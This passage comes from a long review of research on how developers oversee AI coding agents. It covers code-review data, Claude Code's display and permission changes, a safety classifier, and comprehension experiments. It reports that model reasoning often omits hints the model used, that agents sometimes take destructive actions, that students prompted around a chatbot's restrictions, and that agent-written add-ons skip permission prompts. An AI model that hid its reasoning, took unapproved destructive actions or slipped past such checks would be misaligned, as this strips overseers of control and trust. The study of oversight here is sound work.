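After the target, pull requests with the AI label changed about 56 per cent more lines than the same authors' other pull requests. The median was 66 lines against 41. After adjusting for size, the labelled pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the merge, and 22 per cent longer overall. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers paid closer attention. It could also mean that authors need longer to answer questions about code they did not write.

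Developers merged labelled and unlabelled pull requests at about the same rate, which is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient. Colleagues were also equally likely to review either. The fall in human review therefore seems to have affected all kinds of changes, although by the end few unlabelled ones were left to compare.

He and colleagues also found that reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. But at April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, while the number of all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. A team that used to open 100 pull requests a month, two of them reverts, would now open 180, with about 2.8 reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 2 to 1.6 per cent, even though the team would have more changes to undo.

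Labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. This figure does not measure how often developers undid AI-authored changes. It is almost no evidence about the quality of AI's code, because a developer can usually undo a change with a button and doesn't need an agent to do it.

Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of a labelled change than within a week of an unlabelled one. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. These measures count only faults that someone noticed and acted on quickly, and faults may take longer to find when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower damage remains possible.

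### What a review record leaves out

At the web shop, a reviewer who spends half an hour on the password-reset page and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves it without opening a file, an approval without a comment. At He and colleagues' company, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers reading less could explain this, but so could better code or a good AI review beforehand, since either would leave them less to comment on.

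The data also leave out the author's own reading, because the researchers counted only reviews by other people. When a change had no human review, its author may have read every line the agent wrote or none of them. Elapsed time doesn't show how closely anyone read the code either, since a pull request that waits two days may get two minutes of attention.

### Other records disagree

In public projects, human review of agent pull requests has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review in its GitHub data fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. The share may have been high at first because early users were trying agents on their own projects, with nobody else to review the code. The company's 32 per cent, by contrast, covers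 all its pull requests after it reorganised review around AI.

The comparison also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the GitHub data, 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, and the comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5 per cent. Agents' changes get independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if she counts as the author.

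Some workplaces put more human effort into review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who found that AI raised the number of pull requests by 23 per cent. Reviewers' comments per pull request rose by 35 per cent, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14 per cent. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, a delay consistent with the weak-link model when people keep reviewing code. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in finished software.

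Agents' changes may also wait because nobody feels responsible for them. *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report by ETN, covers data on 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations. The data came from LinearB, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. Agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. The best-performing organisations merged 79 per cent of agents' pull requests within 30 days, against 92 per cent of people's, while weaker organisations merged only 37 per cent of agents'. He and colleagues found no such gap, perhaps because each labelled change at their company had a human author to see it through.

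### What reviewers report about their own reading

Surveys can cover how much attention developers give to the code they review, which company records miss. In November 2026, LeadDev published a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82 per cent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58 per cent said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11 per cent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

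CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers worry about human review. The 26 per cent figure also excludes respondents who were fairly confident. Partial understanding is not new, since reviewers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird in 2012 that understanding a change was the hardest part of the job. The survey is better evidence that people often review code manually without fully understanding it than of how much worse the problem has become.

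In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers directly about changes in code review. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and used the results to design a survey. The paper does not name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there. In July and August 2026, the researchers emailed the survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on a pull request, and 2,590 responded, about 9 per cent. Only those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding answered the questions about change. At most 322 people responded to each statement below, except the one on keeping up.

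| Since AI-assisted coding began | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted to higher-level concerns, such as design | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
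| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing is less useful for understanding the codebase | 43% | 38% |
| The description lacked the context I needed | 20% | 47% |

The split on understanding the codebase could be due to chance. The other differences are statistically clear, and descriptions have improved, as expected when an agent writes them. But the answers depend on memory, and people who struggle with review may have been more likely to respond. Heavy reviewers gave a more negative account than the random sample. Several interviewees said that authors repeated the same mistakes or handled comments badly, while survey respondents reported both less often than before.

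The interviews help explain why developers read code less closely when there is more of it. One developer used to review a reliable colleague's work less rigorously, which saved time for riskier changes. Now that he cannot tell how much of it the colleague wrote or checked, he feels that everything needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's work. Others described pressure from the people submitting code. "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review," one said. Another recalled an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken how people normally view their mail. His team realised this only after the code had gone in.

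Some interviewees welcomed the shift to higher-level review because AI reviewers had already removed the small errors. Others had stopped checking details for lack of time. The 71 per cent includes both groups, but the shift is an improvement only for the first. A reviewer who thinks only about design may also miss a single-line flaw like the "no such account" message.

In several vendor surveys, developers report a heavier review workload. About 81 per cent of developers surveyed by Harness, which sells software delivery tools, said they had spent more time on code review since adopting AI, according to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*. In Sonar's survey, 38 per cent found AI-generated code more work to review than human-written code, according to @IT.

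### How far AI review replaces people

At He and colleagues' company, AI review spread mostly alongside human review. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests and AI reviewed 84 per cent, so at least 52 per cent had both. AI was the only reviewer for between 16 and 32 per cent, up from at most 11 per cent at the start, so AI replaced some human review.

The LeadDev survey found that 47 per cent of respondents' organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. This is compatible with the 82 per cent who reported manual review, because a change can go through both. Kerner also reports that 74 per cent always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. That step catches false alarms, but not the faults the AI reviewer misses. An agent that missed the "no such account" problem when it wrote the page may well miss it again. CodeRabbit, which sells a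 separate reviewer, also has an interest in this argument.

AI review may also change how people read code. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports anecdotes of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46 per cent of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54 per cent said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers who rely on the AI review alone would approve changes containing such issues, and the company's records would still list a human review.

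Nevertheless, 78 per cent of respondents who were asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. But people who used or encountered AI review more often did not find it easier to keep up on any of the researchers' measures. Those who had used it themselves found keeping up slightly harder, probably because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. This is only weak evidence that AI review fails to save time, because 93 per cent of respondents had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they reviewed, leaving few others for comparison. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe independent evidence on the tools as limited.

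Even if an AI reviewer found every fault, it would still be unclear who is accountable for the code. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable for how a change behaves in production when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48 per cent chose the person who requested the change and 14 per cent chose the person who approved it.

### How shallow review could feed on itself

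The study of 3,100 practitioner opinions tries to explain how these effects connect. The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used a language model to remove those that were not about code review. They then drew a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant ones written in 2025 and 2026. Three AI annotators labelled each passage and attached a quotation to every label. One was instructed to be neutral, one to look for ways AI harms review, and one to look for ways it helps. The researchers used the resulting 4,838 labels to build a causal model, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

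How closely a reviewer reads and how skilled she is have the most links to other factors. Practitioners say that reviewers skim when they have a heavy load, and also when the code is polished, because it gives them little reason to slow down. A reviewer who skims does not learn how the system works, so she reviews the next change less well. Attention to architecture only partly prevents this, because she can think hard about the design and still not know what the individual lines do. Distrust of AI-written code makes people read more closely but more slowly.

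Practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review improves quality and security. They also disagreed about whether review rules cause delay. Under the model, both views on delay can be right, because the effect depends on the rule. Requiring a person to approve every change slows everything down, while requiring approval only for risky changes lets the rest through quickly. The second kind of rule depends on someone recognising which changes are risky, and in LeadDev's survey, 68 per cent said that reviewers do not consistently know which ones need closer scrutiny.

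This theory describes what practitioners believe. Enthusiasts and vendors write more than their share of such posts, language models may have written some of them, and other researchers could have built a different model from the same labels. In He and colleagues' records, the share of changes with a commented review fell as the load on reviewers grew, which fits the theory's first step. The records don't measure what the reviewers understood, so the later steps, in which skimming leads to lost knowledge and then to worse reviews, still rest on opinion.

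## What agent interfaces show, and how closely developers follow the work

The developer who set the task can step in before a reviewer sees the finished change, provided the agent's interface shows her what it is doing. In early 2026, Anthropic reduced what Claude Code displays by default, and some users complained that they could no longer catch mistakes as they happened. A developer can recover some of the missing information from the finished code but not all of it, so how much these users lost depends on which information disappeared.

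### Five things an interface can show

Suppose the agent at the web shop is building the password-reset page. The developer might follow its work in five ways:

| What she can see | Example | What it could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent reads | It opens the sign-in code for staff accounts | It is copying from the wrong part of the shop |
| Its reasoning | It plans to tell visitors when an address is unknown, to help with typing errors | It has misunderstood what the page must hide |
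| Its commands | It installs a new package for sending email | The shop will depend on software nobody asked for |
| Its diffs | A new line contains the "no such account" message | The flaw is now in the code |
| The final code | The new page sits beside a sign-in page that keeps accounts secret | The two pages treat the same question differently |

A developer who misses the diffs and final code while the agent works can still read them before the merge. The code doesn't show which files the agent read or how it reasoned, so the developer can see this information only during the session unless the program keeps a record. Only some commands have effects that appear in the diff. Installing a package usually changes a file included in the diff, but deleting rows from the live customer database does not, and reading about the deletion afterwards doesn't restore the data.

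An interface can also show an action without asking permission for it, so a developer may see commands that she never approved. When the interface does ask, she may approve a command without reading it.

The table below lists Claude Code's defaults after the 2026 changes. The sources are Anthropic's changelog for the product (2026), posts by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, and an account of the permission system in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

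| | Default in Claude Code | How to see or control more |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | A count, with the current file named while the agent is reading (February) | Verbose mode lists the file paths |
| Reasoning | Hidden (February) | A setting brings back summaries |
| Commands | On screen; in new sessions a classifier decides whether they may run (August) | Rules can require a prompt for particular commands |
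| Diffs | On screen; the same classifier replaces approval of each edit (August) | The developer can compare versions in her editor |
| Final code | In the project's files, outside the conversation | The developer opens the files |

The classifier is a separate AI system that checks whether an action is destructive, irreversible or unauthorised. The August date applies to individual and team subscriptions. OpenAI's Codex also shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

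### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Until early 2026, Claude Code printed the path of each file as the agent opened it. Version 2.1.20 replaced those paths with summary lines such as "Read 3 files", which the user could expand with a keyboard shortcut. It likewise showed the number of search patterns instead of the patterns themselves.

Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reports that developers wanted the names back so they could check security, confirm that the agent had the right context, review a conversation later, and stop a mistaken run before it used up their token allowance. Anthropic replied that the simpler display let people focus on "what matters, diffs and bash/mcp outputs", meaning changes to the code and the results of commands and connected tools.

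Boris Cherny gave a longer explanation on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote that when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, the model could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. It now often ran for minutes or hours, and the output could overwhelm a terminal, a text window with little space and one font size. Anthropic's staff had used the condensed display for more than a month before its release. He said most users preferred it, but gave no figures.

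This reasoning works if a developer's main job is to judge the result, but several people in the discussion used the file names to catch an agent's mistakes early. One chief technology officer said that in a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names may belong to unrelated parts of the business. He saw an agent go to the wrong part at least once a day. He wanted to see what it was reading in the first three seconds, before he switched to another task. Reading the diff would also have exposed the mistake, but only after the agent had built on it.

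His case weakens the argument that showing more output clutters the interface, because he needed very little output, and only briefly. A count showed him none of it. Another user asked what anyone could do with the knowledge that the agent had read two files.

A chief technology officer who uses a screen reader objected for a different reason. Sighted developers can skip text they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. File paths had been short enough to listen to. The new display offered only "no information" or "all information", because the existing verbose mode added reasoning, full file contents and transcripts from subagents (helper agents that the main one starts).

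Anthropic then removed most output other than file paths from verbose mode and made it available through the keyboard shortcut instead. Cherny also promised to shorten the subagent output in the next release. Some users still found the mode too wordy, and one asked why Anthropic had kept the name when it no longer described the mode. According to the changelog, an update on 17 February made the default display show the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent worked.

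That update largely gives the first executive what he asked for, but he has to be watching while the agent reads the file, because the file's name appears only then. The update is less useful to someone who wants to review the conversation later.

The discussion cannot show how many users wanted the file names back, since people with a complaint had more reason to comment. One participant instead asked for an option to hide all the code. Cherny expected that better models might let Anthropic hide more, but wrote, "I don't think we're there yet."

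Some of the difficulty in following an agent's work comes from the terminal. One user said that Cursor was slower but gave a better sense of what the agent was doing. Another preferred Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code because it had more room and was easier to scroll. In March, Anthropic added a view to that extension that lets developers read the agent's plan as a document and comment on it.

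### Hidden reasoning

In February 2026, Claude Code also stopped displaying the model's reasoning by default. Cherny, posting as bcherny, wrote that Anthropic hid it "since most people don't look at it", and that leaving out the summaries made responses faster. He said the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself.

Some users said they did read the reasoning, to stop the agent when it went in the wrong direction, to find instructions they had forgotten to give, and to work out why a run had failed. One had written a program that checked the reasoning for the word "pragmatic", which in his experience meant a shortcut. Whenever the word appeared, the program interrupted the agent and told it to make the correct fix instead.

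Other participants doubted that the reasoning was a reliable guide. One cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models a hint and checked that they had used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time, though both are now old models. Another participant had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so interrupting at every odd remark would also stop good work.

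A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning includes the mistaken assumption that customers should learn whether their address is on file, the developer at the web shop can correct it. But sensible reasoning is poor evidence that the code is right, because it may omit something that influenced the code.

Unlike collapsing file names, hiding the reasoning also changed the transcripts saved on the user's machine, which Cherny noted no longer contain the raw reasoning when it is hidden. He was replying to a user who had studied his own logs and concluded that the model's reasoning had become about two-thirds shorter by late February. Cherny attributed changes in that period to new defaults, under which the model adjusted how long it reasoned and later used a medium level of effort. The user then accused Anthropic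 of hiding the reasoning so that customers would not notice the reduction. He offered no direct evidence of that motive, but customers could no longer use their transcripts to check how much the model was reasoning.

### What experienced developers did when researchers watched

People who complain about an interface care about what it shows, so they may not be typical of developers who work with agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 developers working with agents and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. The observations and survey took place between August and October 2025, before Opus 4.5 and the changes to Claude Code's display.

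Each observed developer chose a task and worked on it for 45 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions for 30 minutes. Eight worked on tasks for their jobs and five on open-source or personal projects. Cursor and Claude Code were the most common tools.

Eleven of the 13 developers had a feature to design, and all 11 kept control of the design. The other two were debugging. Of the 11, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one asked the agent to improve a plan he had written. Two plans ran to about 70 steps, but the developers who made them never let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. The median developer gave the agent 1.8 steps per prompt.

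How they checked the code depended on how well they knew the work:

| Developers | Familiar with the task? | How they followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Carefully reviewed every change |
| 3 | No | Did not necessarily read the code; watched the agent's decisions and tested the program |
| 1 | No | Wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing code |

The three in the middle row questioned some of the agent's work. Two refused packages that the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger (a tool that runs a program step by step) to deal with faulty code. They followed the commands and the program's behaviour more closely than the diffs. That can catch a page that doesn't load, but a developer who tests a reset page with their own address would not see the "no such account" message.

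Four of the 13 monitored the agent's reasoning, though the group is too small for that share to mean much. The result is compatible both with Cherny's claim that most people don't look at the reasoning and with the complaints from those who do.

The survey respondents described similar habits. One wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering." On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they rated how often they had to change the agent's code at 3.0 on average. Twenty-three considered agents unsuitable for producing code that needs no checking or correction, while five considered them suitable. Nobody thought agents should work entirely on their own.

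Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals do not "vibe code", which means trusting the agent's code without reviewing it carefully. The evidence that developers plan and supervise closely is fairly good. The evidence that they read the code is weaker. Of the 12 developers who had an agent write code, nine read it carefully, and the other three, who were all new to the area they were working in, did not necessarily read it. The share of careful readers is about the same as the share who said they read every line in METR's first trial.

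The observed developers may also have been unusually careful because they knew researchers were watching, had to explain what they were doing, and worked for only 45 minutes. Someone who checks every change in a short session may not do so at the end of a long day. The survey had a different bias because the researchers emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI projects, and about 6 per cent responded. Huang and colleagues expect better tools to reduce the need to read code line by line, though they think production software will still need human supervision.

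### Who developers think should do what

In August and September 2026, Ververs and colleagues asked developers who should carry out each of 19 activities, with answers ranging from the human alone to the agent alone. The table shows answers from the 171 respondents who used coding agents at least monthly.

| Activity | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
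| Deciding that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Tracing code paths and summarising how parts work | 7% | 23% | 70% |

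Most respondents want a person to make the final decision, but far fewer want a person to do most of the work that informs it. A developer who followed the majority in every row could approve a change without ever opening the code, relying on the agent's summary to know what she was approving.

Ververs and colleagues compared these answers with the practices of four early adopters in 2025, who judged which information mattered and split the work into reviewable chunks themselves. By 2026, respondents on average wanted to share both jobs with the agent. The researchers attribute this change to agents becoming better at planning and managing their own context. File names then become more useful, because they let a developer check which information the agent chose.

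The survey also described two styles of work. In one, the developer hands over a clearly defined task and judges the result. In the other, she works alongside the agent, which takes continuous attention but leaves her with a good understanding of the code. Among agent users, 34 per cent preferred working alongside the agent on a familiar task that was easy to check, compared with 78 per cent for unfamiliar code with subtle requirements, where mistakes would be hard to spot and the developer would maintain the result.

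This preference fits poorly with what Huang and colleagues saw, since the developers in their study who did not necessarily read the code were all doing unfamiliar work. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because watching an agent's decisions is a form of close attention, and the observed developers may not have expected to maintain what they built. But reading unfamiliar code is slow, so people may intend to follow it closely and then settle for checking whether the program runs.

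One respondent said he remained responsible for the code but found reading it boring and had to push himself to do it. He ended up feeling that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works." By contrast, someone who had been coding for almost 30 years never wanted to write another line.

The answers describe what people should do, which may be better than what they actually do. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and 63 per cent of those who gave a country worked in Germany. Ververs and colleagues found similar answers elsewhere but warn against reading the percentages as estimates for all developers.

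### What approvals and interruptions measure

Anthropic can directly observe some of what its users do in Claude Code. For the product's first year, users had to approve each action by default. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, that in the early days she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often refused permission.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, found that people moved away from this default as they gained experience. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with at least 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. The interruption rate also rose, from 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users.

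Anthropic's interpretation, as quoted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene "only when needed". Fewer approvals can indeed go with the same amount of oversight. Suppose three developers each run a session in which the agent takes 40 actions, one of them wrong:

| Developer | What she does | Approvals | Refusals | Interruptions | Stops the mistake? |
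|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads each prompt | 39 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | Auto-approves, but watches the diffs | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| C | Presses "yes" while reading her email | 40 | 0 | 0 | No |

B oversees the work as well as A does without approving anything, while C approves the most but doesn't oversee the work. A fourth developer who auto-approved everything and stopped watching would have no manual approvals or interruptions on record, and neither would one who auto-approved everything but watched closely while the agent made no mistakes.

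The change of settings alone could explain the rise in interruptions, so the rise does not show that experienced users are more watchful either. A developer who approves each action can refuse the bad ones and has little need to interrupt. If only auto-approving users interrupted, and at a constant rate, doubling their share from 20 to 40 per cent would double the overall rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The observed rise was to about 9 per cent. This calculation is rough because the two measures cover slightly different groups of users and may have different denominators. The most experienced users are also a selected group, since people who disliked working with the agent probably stopped before their 750th session.

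An interruption shows that a user noticed something they wanted to change. Neither measure records faults that users missed, so Anthropic cannot tell from these data whether users intervene whenever they need to.

How closely developers can follow an agent also depends on how long it works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a developer to wait and watch. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from a threshold of under 25 minutes in October 2025. Few people will watch a terminal for that long, whatever it shows. Anthropic reported in a later study, covering about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. That time includes periods when the agent is working and the developer is looking at something else.

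### From permission prompts to a classifier

Many users were already avoiding permission prompts by the time Anthropic made the classifier the default on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version in June had written their own rules to let certain commands through, and 62 per cent of users had turned prompts off or ticked "do not ask again" at least once.

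When prompted, people approved 97 per cent of individual commands, but they rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans for a whole task. The article takes this as evidence that people examine plans but approve commands without checking them closely. That may be true, but most commands are harmless, so even an attentive developer would approve nearly all of them. People also reject plans for other reasons, such as having changed their minds about what they want.

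An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives better evidence. While each person worked with the agent, the researchers secretly replaced one routine permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. About 17 per cent of testers blocked the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with 5 per cent when it appeared after more than 50 prompts.

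Even at the start, before fatigue could explain much, about five testers in six let the dangerous command through. However, they were working in isolated test environments where a mistake would not harm them, and people may take more care with their own files. The later decline in the catch rate is harder to interpret without knowing whether the researchers chose the timing at random, since testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest. The article does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic also sells the product and had just changed its default.

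The article cites a similar pattern in *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. The study found that as people used agents for longer, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on individual lines fell by 22 per cent. Either habit or better code could explain both changes.

Production data support the experiment's result, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for further review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved severe unintended harm, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. Flagged sessions are an unusual sample, and because people did not choose their settings at random, the difference could partly reflect the kind of work each group was doing.

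The classifier can stop an agent from taking dangerous actions, such as deleting data or publishing a private report. Anthropic still recommends that a person check high-risk changes to live systems. The classifier is not designed to detect that a password-reset page reveals who shops at the store. A developer who no longer has to answer 50 prompts could spend the time reading diffs, as Anthropic said it wanted, or could stop looking at the code altogether.

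Since 30 October, developers reviewing Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions cannot approve an action that is not fully visible, for instance because the terminal window is too short. However, since 9 November, when the agent writes a "mod" (a small add-on to Claude Code), the mod's actions no longer trigger a permission prompt, even if the user's rules would normally require one. Outright bans and company policies still apply.

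### What an interface experiment would have to test

None of these studies varied only the display and counted the faults developers caught. The experiment with testers compared people with a classifier, and everyone saw the same kind of prompt. Huang and colleagues watched people use tools they had chosen, and Anthropic's usage data compare users with different amounts of experience. These studies therefore don't test whether hiding file names or reasoning makes developers miss mistakes, as some complain, or whether a shorter display helps people concentrate on the diffs, as Anthropic argues.

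A fair test would give every developer the same task and the same recorded agent run, with several kinds of faults planted in it. Researchers would randomly show some developers the file names and others only the number of files. One kind of fault might result from the agent reading the wrong file, and another might be visible only in the diff. If both sides in the dispute are right, file names would help developers catch the first kind sooner but distract them from the second.

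If developers catch faults as rarely as the testers did, the trial would need about 600 developers in each group to detect an improvement from 14 to 20 per cent. This assumes the usual standards of a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Using easier faults, or several per developer, would reduce the number needed.

Anthropic could run part of such a test on its own users, because Claude Code already fetches settings that let the company turn features on and off remotely. It could show file names to a random half of users, then compare how soon the two groups interrupt the agent, how much of its work they later undo, and how many tokens they use. Researchers could then tell whether seeing the names changes what developers do, but to learn whether developers catch more faults, they would also need to know which faults were there.

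## Experiments on whether developers understand agent-written code

A developer can watch every diff as it appears and still not be able to say what the code does, so researchers have to test understanding with questions or tasks involving the code. Several experiments from 2026 did this soon after people had worked with AI. People who left more of the writing to AI generally knew less about the resulting code. But many of the participants were students or junior developers, and only one of the controlled comparisons measured how using an agent affects comprehension.

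### Ways to measure comprehension

Suppose the web shop wants to know how well the developer understands the password-reset page on the day it goes live.

| Method | Example at the web shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | Which of these two versions of the link-checking code is yours? | People can understand code without remembering its wording |
| Reasoning questions | What would happen if this condition were missing? | General programming knowledge may be enough |
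| Extending the code | Limit each customer to three reset emails an hour | The result also depends on how good the existing code is |
| Finding planted faults | Someone has made old links work and new ones fail; find the line | She knows there is a fault to find |
| Explaining the code | Describe how the page decides that a link has expired | Someone has to grade the answer |
| Rating her own understanding | "I understand how this code works", from 1 to 5 | Her confidence may be misplaced |

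### Building a small game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) recruited 59 computer science students at two American colleges and kept the 54 who passed their attention checks. On average, the students had been coding for about five years and using AI to code for 16 months. After a short quiz on web programming, each had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses. The game uses a five-by-five board, players place two symbols per turn, and the first to fill a row or column wins.

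The researchers randomly gave each student one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, displayed its edits as diffs the student could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only general help with syntax, in examples a few lines long. The researchers instructed it to think like an educator who doesn't want to give away the answer. Five students wrote prompts to try to get around the chatbot's restrictions.

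The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had up to 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this part. The researchers had not mentioned either test beforehand, and only 16 per cent of students said they had expected to extend their game.

Students with the agent finished the first task sooner and met more of its requirements. But they did worse on the questions by more than 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), conventionally a large effect. They averaged about 67 per cent, against 84 per cent for students with the chatbot, when the four types of question are weighted equally.

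| What the student had to do | Agent | Chatbot | *d* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in her code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| Pick her own code from two versions that do the same thing | 59% | 96% | 1.87 | Below 0.001 |
| Say what a piece of her code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Predict what a change to her code would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 | 0.916 |

The largest gap is in how well developers recognise their own code. Agent users scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although they had been able to read every diff. But this question tests memory for wording, which matters least for oversight. A developer who knows exactly what a loop does may not remember which of two equivalent ways it was written.

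The gap on questions about the code's purpose is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know what a function is for can hardly judge whether it does its job. But even some of these answers depended on general knowledge. One question was about how a style rule selects the parts of the page it applies to, and students with the chatbot had just spent most of an hour practising this kind of thing.

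The two groups scored almost the same on predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how the website behaves. The first explanation is doubtful, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. But each student answered only three such questions, so the data are still compatible with agent users scoring up to 18 percentage points lower.

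The students preferred the agent to the chatbot, and one said of working with it, "I didn't have to think at all." But those with the agent rated their understanding lower, and across both groups these ratings correlated with test scores. This gives some support to surveys in which professionals report limited confidence in their understanding of AI-generated code.

### Whether the agent made the game harder to extend

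Agent users did about as well as the others at extending their code without the agent, a task they might be expected to struggle with if they understood the code less well. After adjusting for the background quiz, their average score was about 4 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from −16 to +24.

Balepur and colleagues nevertheless argue that poor comprehension held agent users back, and that their slight advantage reverses after controlling for accuracy on the first task. A simplified statistical model in the paper divides the difference between the groups as follows:

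| Route from the agent to the extension score | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Through a more accurate first version | +17.7 | +5.0 to +30.4 |
| Through lower comprehension | −20.4 | −34.0 to −6.9 |
| Everything else | +6.5 | −18.4 to +31.4 |
| Total | +3.8 | −16.3 to +23.9 |

Subtracting the first row from the total leaves about −14 points, roughly the reversal they describe. However, the tool also affects accuracy on the first task. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but that similarity is lost when researchers compare only students with the same score on that task.

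Almost everyone with the agent did well on the first task, whatever their background. With the chatbot, students who knew more did better. So a comparison at the same high score compares ordinary agent users with the strongest chatbot users, who would probably have extended their games better anyway. Adjusting for the background quiz corrects part of this, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure every difference in students' ability and determination. The estimate for comprehension has the same weakness, because the researchers didn't assign comprehension at random either.

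The researchers did have a reason to make the adjustment. Six of the 12 rules for grading the extension count as broken if the first game has no working turns or no way to detect a win. A student who ran out of time on the first task could therefore lose marks on the second, however well she understood her code. But a better starting version is one of the benefits of using an agent, and an estimate that excludes it describes a situation no developer is in. The unadjusted result better answers the practical question, and it is consistent with a sizeable gain or loss.

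### Copied prompts and auto-accepted edits

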